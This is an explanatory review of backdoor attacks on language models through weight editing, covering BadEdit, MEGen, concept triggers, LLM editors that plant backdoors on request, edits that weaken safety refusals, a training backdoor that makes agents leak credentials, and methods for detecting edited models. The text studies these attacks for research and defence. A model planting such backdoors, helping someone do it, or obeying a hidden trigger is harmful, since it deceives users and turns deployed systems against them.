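Before BadEdit, attackers usually planted backdoors by fine-tuning a model on examples that contained the trigger and a wrong label. Li and colleagues tested how well this worked on GPT-2 XL when the model classified film reviews as positive or negative. They also measured how much accuracy the model lost on an unrelated question-answering test.

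| Examples available | Attack success rate (%) | Loss on the unrelated test (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,349 | 99.37 | 29.00 | 2.2 hours |
| 1,500 | 97.37 | 26.31 | 0.5 hours |
| 150 | 89.49 | 27.06 | 0.2 hours |
| 15 | 73.65 | 24.94 | 200 seconds |

Using fewer examples made the attack less reliable but hardly reduced the damage. Li and colleagues reported that BadEdit achieved success rates of up to 100% with 15 examples and about 120 seconds of editing, with small side effects on clean inputs. They tested it on text classification, fact-checking and conversation. The models were GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025).

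Editing saved little time over fine-tuning on the same 15 examples. Its larger advantages were that it was more reliable and did less damage to the model's other abilities. But the comparison used only one basic fine-tuning recipe, and better ones have since appeared.

People who download a model often train it further, which tends to weaken ordinary edits. Li and colleagues reported that BadEdit's success rate stayed close to 100% after instruction tuning or training on a particular task. They attribute this to the rarity of the trigger. If the trigger never appears in the new training text, training is unlikely to change how the model responds to it.

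### Free-form answers and triggers that are concepts

Most people use language models to write, not to choose between two labels as in sorting film reviews, so MEGen plants a message in free-form text. Qiu and colleagues describe the edit as a change from (t, e, c) to (t, e, c'), where t is the trigger, e the kind of task and c the character of the output. When the trigger appears in that kind of task, the model should still do the task but also include content the attacker chose.

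Qiu and colleagues tested MEGen mainly on Llama-2-7b-chat, using about a thousand test items for each of five tasks, including news summarisation and question answering. The edit took fewer than 30 examples and under 500 seconds. They report high success rates across the tasks, and found that success did not rise in proportion to the number of examples.

The scoring favoured the attack. The researchers searched each output for keywords, asked GPT-4 to check the outputs that failed, and then reviewed the remaining failures by hand. Because only failures were rechecked, each later step could raise the success rate but not lower it. The planted content was also fixed in advance. MEGen can work a chosen message into fluent text, but this is much less than planting a general disposition.

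The trigger can also be a concept instead of a specific word. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls concepts a natural next step for triggers, because language models already represent and manipulate concepts. An editing method called Concept-ROT uses concept triggers, so the backdoor responds to what a text is about. In the equation, the trigger's keys now come from many texts on one topic, and the edit has to respond to what those keys share. This is easier if the layer represents the topic in roughly the same direction across those texts.

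A concept trigger would be hard to find by searching for strange strings. Zhou and colleagues consider triggers based on meaning, style or sentence structure stealthier than those based on particular characters or words. But the attacker loses some control over when the backdoor activates, because topics have no sharp boundary and users unaware of the backdoor may raise the topic by chance.

Edits of this general type can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

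### Weight-space programming

BadEdit and MEGen both follow a fixed formula. In weight-space programming, by contrast, a general-purpose language model carries out a plain-language instruction by inspecting another network's weights and choosing how to rewrite them, without using gradient descent. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced the idea in a November 2026 blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, based on experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

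*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) summarises the post's large claims. According to the post, a model examined the weights of a small network and named the game that the network had learned to play. It also wrote other game-playing networks from scratch that beat conventionally trained ones, and repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights. The post also claims that changing 131,072 weights (0.016%) in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, raised its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%.

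Some of the claims didn't rest on the weights alone. In the game experiment, the prompt explained what each input to the network represented, and several other experiments let the editor use Python or run the target network a limited number of times. An editor that can test its changes may find a good one by trial and error. The model also couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, and could do so only after inspecting their attention patterns.

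Other researchers responded within weeks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lists their reactions, including one post that reported a successful reproduction and another that called the Qwen result misleading. The paper itself reports that models could write a game-playing strategy as computer code before they could write it as network weights.

Ahmed tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could read a network's weights by giving it those of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools. The model found real patterns. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, it noticed that four outputs behaved differently from the other six, which matches the division between vehicles and animals. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, the model still found the group of four, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, and its interpretations of nine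 pairs of classes were all wrong. It also described a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos, and named the output for trees "frog".

Ahmed concludes that the model combined correct local arithmetic with guesses based on well-known datasets. Most of the tests were single runs, and following about 125,000 weights without a calculator may be beyond any reader. The results show that a correct guess about a famous dataset is poor evidence that a model has understood the weights, but they don't refute the original claims, because Ahmed tested neither GPT-6 Astra nor editing.

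A small edit can raise a model's test score without adding any skill. *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (Sato, 2026) compares 600 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B before and after Claude Opus 5.5 edited it. Correct answers rose from 44 to 77 under a strict standard and from 64 to 100 under a looser one that ignored formatting. By the looser standard, only the edited model was right in 64 pairs. In 36 of those, the original had already calculated the right value but failed to submit it, and in 13 the edit corrected the calculation itself. The looser totals also imply that the edited model got 28 answers wrong that the original had got right.

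A backdoor doesn't require a new skill either. A model that can sort news articles can already output every category, so the attacker only needs to link one of them to the trigger.

### Tests of editing ability

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested weight-space programming more systematically, with 42 tasks and strict limits on running the target network. It multiplies the gain on a task by penalties for damage, large edits and compute use, so a useless edit scores close to zero however small it is. A 10% loss of other abilities reduces the score by a fifth. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1.

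| Kind of task | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repairing a network | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |

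The best models wrote small working networks without running them. But Marasini and colleagues conclude that the models can't yet patch language models, and the three Claude models did no better than guessing at telling an impossible edit from a difficult one. The scores are lower bounds because any run that the benchmark's automatic audit flags as possible cheating gets zero, and nobody had reviewed the flagged runs, which included 11 of Opus 5.5's 77. GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks, so its repair score of 0.571 isn't directly comparable with the others. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra.

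Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had more success with simpler tasks, such as turning a word into its opposite. They gave four leading models 16 examples of each task and asked them to edit Qwen2.5-0.5B to do the task without examples in the prompt. These editor models could run Qwen up to 50 times but could not compute gradients. In finished runs, the edited models averaged 88.5% to 93.0% accuracy, depending on the editor, and the highest figure came from an editor with a longer turn limit. Four kinds of training on the same 16 examples reached 86.5% to 88.2%.

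Much of that small advantage came from extra examples, which the editors wrote from their own knowledge after recognising the tasks. When the researchers gave those examples to the fine-tuning methods too, the two approaches were about equally accurate. With only the original 16 examples, GPT-6 Astra's edits averaged 81.0%, several points below fine-tuning.

The editors could choose any method, and many chose one close to ROME's. Of 87 updates the researchers read from the weights, 32 consisted of key-value units in which the key detected the format of the prompt and the value supplied the task. A backdoor has the same structure, except that the key detects a trigger instead of a format. The edits were also sensitive to wording, a familiar weakness. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy after Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%. An editor given the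 four test wordings in advance averaged 78% across them, but changed far more weights.

### Whether the language model is necessary

The same kinds of edit may not require a language model. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, built a fixed program that measures a network's weights and internal activity, selects one of a few standard corrections, and keeps it only if test results improve. In one comparison, Yao damaged a network of 50,000 weights and counted how often each method restored most of its accuracy. An 8-billion-weight language model succeeded once in five attempts, and a 27-billion-weight model succeeded four times. The fixed program succeeded every time and took 0.16 seconds, compared with 127 seconds for the larger model.

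The fixed program also raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's MATH-500 score from 9.6% to 29.6% under a tight limit on output length, without a language model as editor. The program mainly stopped the model from repeating expressions of doubt until it reached that limit. The original 48.1% may therefore also have come partly from removing an obstacle, though the two tests used different settings.

Yao designed the program for particular kinds of faults and did not compare it with GPT-6 Astra. It repairs and recalibrates networks but doesn't plant backdoors. Skianis and Likas found that a scripted version of the construction the editors used most almost matched the editors on opposites and capital cities, but averaged 37.5% on translation into French and failed almost completely on arithmetic. Unlike a fixed script, a strong language model can adapt its edit to the task.

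BadEdit and MEGen had already shown that a formula is enough to plant a backdoor. Using a language model to plant one might still make the attack available to someone who can't write or run the code.

### Backdoors from a plain-language instruction

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, tested this with five language models as editors. Their targets were a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a 494-million-weight model they had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. Each backdoor had to make the target choose one particular category whenever the trigger was present.

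The editor received the target's weights and an instruction describing the behaviour. It had no examples from the task, could not run the target or compute gradients, and did not see the test results. It could look up the model's vocabulary for Qwen and public reference material for the two image networks. BadEdit, in contrast, uses examples and runs the model to find its keys and values.

The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, followed by accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For comparison, it includes ordinary training on examples that contained the trigger.

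| Editor | Digit network | ResNet-18 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 / 94.99 | 1.29 / 91.96 | 0.94 / 94.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 / 94.99 | 100 / 90.53 | 100 / 94.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 / 94.99 | 100 / 83.54 | 0.88 / 94.45 |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 / 94.99 | 100 / 85.83 | 0.94 / 80.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 / 94.99 | 100 / 69.47 | 3.45 / 75.52 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100 / 94.99 | 1.29 / 91.60 | 0.99 / 94.75 |
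| Ordinary training | 99.82 / 95.19 | 94.58 / 90.67 | 100 / 94.02 |

All five editors planted a working backdoor in the digit network, and GPT-6 Astra needed to change only six weights to do it. Four succeeded on ResNet-18, but only Astra succeeded on the language model. Two of the other four reduced the language model's ordinary accuracy by 14 and 19 percentage points.

The size of an edit was a poor guide to its effects. Of the successful edits to ResNet-18, DeepSeek's changed the fewest weights but did the most damage: the edited network misclassified 24.41% of ordinary images from other categories as the attacker's category. On Qwen, Astra changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the model. Tencent Hy4 changed over 11 million weights but achieved nothing.

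Astra's result on Qwen is strong evidence that an editor can plant a backdoor in a small language model without running the model. Astra also succeeded on two other versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, including one with no training on news articles. But the researchers gave Qwen a fixed set of categories and took the one it assigned the highest probability, so the test was closer to BadEdit's film reviews than to MEGen's free-form text. They varied the articles but not the trigger's position in them, so the backdoor might not work when the trigger appears elsewhere. They measured false alarms only on ordinary inputs, not on text similar to the trigger, and didn't check Qwen's other abilities.

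The result doesn't contradict WeightBench's finding that models can't yet patch language models. Repairing a faulty model may require working out what is wrong, whereas this attack links a chosen input to an answer the model can already give. WeightBench also didn't include Astra.

Ordinary training achieved the same success rate on Qwen with slightly lower accuracy on clean articles, so an attacker with examples and a graphics card could already do most of what Astra's edit did. Astra's method may reduce the expertise required, but the attacker still needs write access and a capable editor willing to carry out the request. Lazarus, a method published the same month for planting backdoors in AI agents, still depends on a specialised editing procedure.

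Wang, Lu and Li don't estimate how often an attempt succeeds or how often an editor refuses, because they lacked complete records of the requests. The 100% figures measure how the returned models behaved on triggered inputs, not an attacker's chance of obtaining such a model. An attacker can discard failures, so a low success rate per attempt would mainly mean making more attempts. For the four editors that failed on Qwen, the study gives no evidence that another attempt would have worked.

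## What else changes when a model is edited

An edit can go wrong even when the model gives the new answer. The model may fail to update other answers that depend on the edited fact, or it may change unrelated answers. Some edits leave the model unable to write a sentence, and an edit that inserts one harmful answer can make other harmful answers more likely. Edits written by language models can also have side effects. For example, a backdoor written by DeepSeek made ResNet-18 misclassify ordinary images.

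### Consequences that don't follow

Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use this example to show what else the edit should affect. Four other answers should change:

- Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince, because the relation works both ways (*logical generalization*).
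- The professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's profession (*compositionality I*).
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince, should now include Carminowe (*compositionality II*).
- Prince Roger Nelson, the same man under his full name, should have the same new sibling (*subject aliasing*).

The edit should leave Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling (*preservation*) and should not change who his mother is (*relation specificity*).

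Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, by generating questions of all six types from Wikidata. The paper's abstract gives the size as 5,000 edits, but the three subsets add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent true facts, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. The researchers scored only edits that had worked, and only questions the model could answer before the edit. The table shows GPT-2 XL's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three subsets.

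| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

Across all the models and subsets, average accuracy for these editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. Accuracy on subject aliasing never fell below 86.8%, which raised the average. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that planted claims often failed when the question used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines". The results may differ because a Wikidata alias often contains the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince".

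After ROME edits to GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

Some consequences of the edit are missing because ROME stores the fact only under its subject, Prince, so a question about Carminowe's siblings doesn't retrieve it. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records can use the edit only if the model has identified the founder as Prince by the time it reaches the edited layer, because later layers don't store the new fact.

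Putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", gave LLaMA-7B an average score 29 points higher than editing the model with ROME did. With the fact and the question both in the prompt, the model can combine them.

When an edited model failed a ripple question, it usually evaded the question or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer rather than its original one. The edit had disturbed the related facts without updating them. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. After ROME edits to LLaMA, 20.5% of the failed answers were the original ones, 45% were evasions such as "unknown", and 34.5% were wrong or irrelevant.

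All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 of the edits on newer models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, for comparison. According to the paper, the scores are not directly comparable because each averages only the edits that took hold, and that number ranged from 18 to 99. The original results also leave out failed edits, so the same caution applies to them.

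### Overlapping keys

The low relation specificity scores reflect a different kind of failure, in which adding a sibling with ROME usually spoiled other facts about the same person. The unedited GPT-2 XL had answered all the relation specificity questions correctly, but after the edits it scored 37.6%. ROME's key represents the subject and not the relation, so a question about Prince's mother produces almost the same key as one about his siblings.

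The rank-one update also gives the size of the disturbance for any other key k. In the earlier notation, the layer's output shifts by

(v* − Wk*) × [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*].

The expression in square brackets, the overlap between the two keys, is the fraction of the intended change that the other key also receives. It equals 1 for the edited key. In the two-dimensional example, where C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), a similar key such as (0.9, 0.8) has an overlap of 1.025 / 1.25 = 0.82 and receives most of the change. The key (1, −0.25) has an overlap of zero, so its output stays the same.

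Small overlaps between an unrelated fact and many edits can add up. Suppose the fact has an overlap of 0.02 with each of 1,000 edits of the same size. If the edits shift the layer's output in random directions, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total is about √1000 × 0.02 = 0.63 of one full edit. If they all shift it in the same direction, the total is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 full edits.

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) drew four samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts and used ROME to write each sample into GPT-J or GPT-2 XL, one fact at a time. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but answers about neighbouring subjects steadily got worse and the model began to lose facts from earlier edits. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so edits about other subjects must have caused these losses.

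An edit can also affect the model's answers to unrelated prompts. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found in 2023 that adding text about the edited fact to such a prompt could shift the model's answer towards the one introduced by the edit.

These experiments measured the damage but not the keys, so they support the explanation only indirectly. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly proposes that unwanted side effects come mainly from correlations between the model's internal representations. It also points out that the model may organise knowledge differently from people. A tester who checks only the facts that seem related to an edit may therefore miss other facts that the edit damaged.

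### Single edits that wreck a model

After a ROME edit to add the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, GPT-J could no longer write coherent text. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for other cases by applying each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse.

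Across the 21,919 facts in CounterFact, ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. That is fewer than one edit in 250 for each model, so averages over many edits had hidden the problem. In the worst case for GPT-J, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61.4% to zero, and accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, about the same as guessing.

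The usual specificity test could miss wider damage to the model. One edit to GPT-2 XL, about a product called Motion, had a perfect specificity score but raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275. Another edit, about Vanderbilt University, scored zero and left perplexity unchanged.

In most of the edits that wrecked the two GPT models, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". Two research groups independently traced the collapses to a mistake in ROME's published code.

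ROME's formula uses the subject's averaged key, k*, throughout, but the code used the key of the bare prompt, k₀, in some places. It therefore divided the update by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk₀ instead of (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. For most subjects the two keys are similar and the mistake does little harm. But the first token of a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in the GPT models its key is very different from the keys of later tokens. When the subject is that first token, the divisor can be almost zero, which makes the update enormous.

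In the two-dimensional example, suppose the bare key is (1, −0.2). The divisor drops from 1.25 to 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, so the update becomes 25 times as large for the same gap between old and new outputs. The output for the bare key still shifts by the intended 2, so the edit appears to work. But the output for the bystander key (0, 1) now shifts by 40 instead of 1.6.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in real models. In GPT-2 XL, the average divisor was 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that caused collapse. Llama and Mistral models usually avoid collapse because their software puts a marker before every input, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed the marker, these models collapsed too. The 21 collapses in Llama-2-7B are a separate, unexplained case involving names that end in a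 full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

The repair is to use the averaged key throughout. On the edits that had wrecked GPT-2 XL, it cut the highest perplexity from 26,085 to 70.7, compared with 68.8 for the unedited model. However, most such edits then failed. Efficacy was 5% for GPT-2 XL, 31% for GPT-J and 19% for Llama-2-7B, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the unusual bare key. Adding a random passage before each test prompt raised efficacy to between 91% and 100%, but ordinary users don't begin their questions with random text, so these edits would still mostly fail in normal use.

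### Long sequences of edits

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the same mistake and tested the repair on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. When each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model, the repair raised specificity from 75.8% to 80.6%. When all 5,000 were made to one copy in succession, efficacy was 97.9% with the repaired code and 62.4% with the original, but specificity was only 59.5% even with the repair. The model's general abilities continued to decline, which Gupta and colleagues call an inherent limitation of ROME.

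Their efficacy figure comes from CounterFact's headline measure, which is lenient. The 2025 study of realistic testing used different questions and let the model write its answers freely. In that study, a repaired version of ROME scored at most 0.2% after 1,000 edits.

*Model Editing at Scale* used the original code and found that models forgot earlier edits in two phases. Forgetting was gradual until, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 ROME edits, a single edit made the model lose nearly all its earlier edits and its ability to do other tasks. That edit did the same damage when the researchers applied it to an untouched model. The sudden collapse under ROME therefore came from one bad edit, not from the length of the sequence, and the coding mistake in the original code probably explains most such cases.

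Models edited with MEMIT collapsed for another reason. GPT-J withstood about 1,400 MEMIT edits made one at a time, and the edit that finally broke it did no such damage when applied first. Gupta and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradual drift in the edited layers. Training fitted all the layers of the network to each other, so as a few of them move away from their original weights, the others can no longer process their output correctly. The model also lost about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

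*The Butterfly Effect* shows that the effect of successive edits depends heavily on which facts are edited. Yang and colleagues made 107 successive edits to Llama-2-7B, using either ordinary facts or the 107 facts that had each caused at least one collapse. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, at predicting the last word of a passage. Its accuracy before editing was 68.1%.

| Method | After 107 ordinary edits | After 107 hard edits |
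|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 49.2 | 0.0 |

For nearly every combination of editing method and model, the model collapsed within 60 edits on the hard facts. GPT-2 XL did not collapse when edited with MEMIT, but only 23 of those 107 edits worked.

### Unsafe answers after one harmful edit

Editing one answer can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert an answer to one harmful question into Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with safety training. They then asked it other harmful questions, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was unethical. The table gives the percentage of unethical answers before and after the edit, for questions on the edited topic and on other topics.

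| Topic of the edit | Same topic, before / after | Other topics, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 24.6 / 53.4 | 35.4 / 38.1 |
| Fake news | 30.1 / 66.0 | 30.4 / 34.5 |
| Cruelty and violence | 30.7 / 52.5 | 33.3 / 35.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 19.5 / 67.3 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
| Manipulation of learners | 30.7 / 38.4 | 24.3 / 29.1 |
| Weapons technology | 35.3 / 74.3 | 26.4 / 28.5 |

After the edits, the average share of unethical answers rose from about 28% to 59% on the edited topic, but only from 31% to 34% on other topics. Unethical answers also did not generally spread across subjects in a second set of questions, which covered ten broader subjects such as history and medicine. After edits on those subjects, unethical answers on other subjects became more common in three cases and less common in five.

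Hazra and colleagues emphasise how many answers went from ethical to unethical, which makes the edits' effect on other topics look larger. After the hate speech edit, about 16% of answers on other topics went from ethical to unethical, but 13% went from unethical to ethical. With 150 questions per test, a net difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

Key overlap may explain why the effect stayed close to the edited topic. The subject of an edit could be a phrase such as "hate speech and discrimination", and other test questions on that topic contained the same phrase. Those questions would have produced nearly the same key, so the edit would have affected them in much the same way. Hazra and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't account for the bias that spread between social groups after Chen and colleagues' one-sentence edits.

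The effect varied between models. On the same six topics, the average share of unethical answers rose from 30% to 33% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 16% to 24% in Gemma-7B, though Gemma's answers about weapons became much safer. An edit with harmful content lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, only from 46.86% to 46.82%.

### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT's formula makes it costly to disturb ordinary keys but doesn't rule it out. Fang and colleagues introduced AlphaEdit in 2025 to rule it out. Let the columns of K₀ be a sample of keys whose outputs should stay the same. AlphaEdit calculates a matrix P that removes every direction these keys use, so that PK₀ = 0. It then allows only updates of the form ΔP, which gives

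(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀.

The layer therefore returns exactly what it did before for every key in the sample, however large the update is. Within this limit, AlphaEdit looks for the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + λ‖ΔP‖².

The first part writes the new facts, the second preserves previously edited facts, whose keys are in K_p, and the third keeps the update small.

If ordinary text used only the first coordinate in the two-dimensional example, P would be diag(0, 1). The Space Needle edit would then become [[0, 2], [0, 0]], which moves the output for (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged. But ordinary text in that example used both coordinates, with C = diag(4, 1). Treating the less common second coordinate as unused would cause damage of 4, more than the 3.2 caused by the ordinary ROME update.

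*BetaEdit* (2026) points out that ordinary keys in real models typically use every direction to some extent, so no update can leave all their outputs unchanged. AlphaEdit treats rarely used directions as if they were unused, so its edits still change outputs it is meant to protect. On Llama-3-8B, these changes grew with the number of edits and were often larger than MEMIT's.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the method's published success rates after 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100. But the edits reduced specificity on Llama-3-8B from 89.5% to 69.0%. AlphaEdit's guarantee that existing outputs are preserved covers only the keys it sampled, and CounterFact's questions about neighbouring subjects produce other keys.

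AlphaEdit's results varied on newer models. On Qwen2.5-3B, efficacy was 99.8% and specificity fell by only four points. On Gemma-2-2B, efficacy was 45%, possibly because Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the hidden state, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for. On Phi-3, efficacy was 49%, but that result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit. The unedited Phi-3 rated "Paris" and "Berlin" about equally likely where only one was right, which suggests a fault in the test setup.

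Longer sequences gave strange results. The table shows efficacy in per cent on a measure where guessing would score about 50.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the space for safe updates fills up at around 5,000 edits. That wouldn't explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely, and they acknowledge that the recovery could be an evaluation error. The drop at 5,000 edits could also be an error, since four different models fell to almost the same score.

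Suresh and Hariharan's general tests are more convincing because they show a trend. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over 10,000 edits. It also became much worse at telling which requests to refuse after about 5,000 edits, although the edits changed ordinary facts. The edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits. The researchers could not establish whether the AlphaEdit method itself or its published code caused these problems.

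*Moir* (2026) found that AlphaEdit stayed stable on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 for up to 5,000 successive edits, after tuning for each model how rarely used a direction must be to count as free. On Qwen3, scores in school mathematics and programming fell to nearly zero when the protected keys were sampled from Wikipedia text, as is usual, but stayed close to normal with the sample that *Moir* proposes. Wikipedia contains little computer code or worked arithmetic, so the usual sample may have failed to protect the directions used for those skills.

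Researchers are still working on the projection, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists successors that update the protected space as edits accumulate. But a better projection wouldn't supply the missing consequences of an edit, because it preserves the layer's output for a protected key even when the associated fact should change. If Carminowe's key is in the sample, the edit can't add Prince as his brother.

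### How side effects help and hinder an attacker

All of these side effects are a problem for honest maintainers, and also for attackers, because they give users a chance to notice the tampering. Anyone who tries a collapsed model will see that it is broken, and Yang and colleagues could detect a collapse from perplexity on just 50 sentences. But an attacker can run the same check before publishing the model and choose another edit if the model fails.

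Contradictions are harder for an attacker to remove. If a model names Carminowe as Prince's sibling but doesn't name Prince as Carminowe's, a suspicious user has a reason to look further. Unedited models also give contradictory answers, so this wouldn't prove that the model had been edited.

Better editing methods leave fewer such clues. With the repaired ROME code, the worst of 1,000 ordinary edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity only from 68.8 to 70.3, too little for a user to notice. A method that handled ripple effects well would let a maintainer correct a fact properly, but it would also make a planted falsehood consistent with the model's other answers.

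For now, the improvements help attackers more than maintainers, because a single edit with the repaired code does little visible damage, but even AlphaEdit becomes unreliable over thousands of edits.

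## Can an edited model be recognised?

Ordinary use of a model is unlikely to reveal a single well-made edit. Deliberate inspection is more likely to find it, depending mostly on what the inspector already knows or has. Someone who suspects a particular answer can examine the hidden states behind it, and someone with a trusted copy of the base model can subtract one set of weights from the other. An edit is hardest to detect in a model from an unknown publisher, when the inspector has nothing to compare the model to and no hint of what the edit might concern.

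### Testing answers and hidden states

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) uses a classifier to decide whether a fact that a model has just stated came from the original training or from a later edit. The classifier's inputs are the model's hidden states and next-token probabilities. A simple classifier trained on examples of both kinds of fact did well across several editing methods. It had more trouble telling edited facts from unedited ones on related subjects, perhaps because an edit partly changes the related facts too.

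*Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) tries to distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones. The same editing formula can produce either, so knowing that a fact was edited isn't enough to tell whether the edit is harmful.

Both approaches learn from labelled edits made with known methods, and may not work as well on edits that use other methods or concern unfamiliar subjects. They also can detect an edit only if the inspector asks about the edited fact or happens to include a backdoor's trigger in a prompt.

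Without the trigger, a backdoored model can behave almost exactly like the original. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights so that a trigger made the model produce a short marker word. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited and original models agreed on the most likely next token at every position. The average KL divergence between them, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was 0.000015. Two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned identically, except for the random seed, differed by 0.057, nearly 4,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because the models are different, and eight prompts are very few, but ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide a change this small.

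Standard benchmarks don't help much either. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used training rather than editing to plant a backdoor that made agents leak the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026, while still doing the requested task. Scores on four safety and factuality benchmarks didn't reliably separate these agents from agents trained the same way on harmless data, because benchmarks measure average behaviour on inputs without the trigger.

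A less demanding test did separate the poisoned agents from the harmless ones. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, up from 0.6% or less at the lowest setting. The harmless agents never made the call in 12,000 trials. But Pallakonda and colleagues knew which call to search for, and an inspector who didn't would have to recognise it in text that the high temperature had made strange.

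### Subtracting the base model

Subtraction shows which weights have changed, but not what the change means, since harmless fine-tuning changes weights too.

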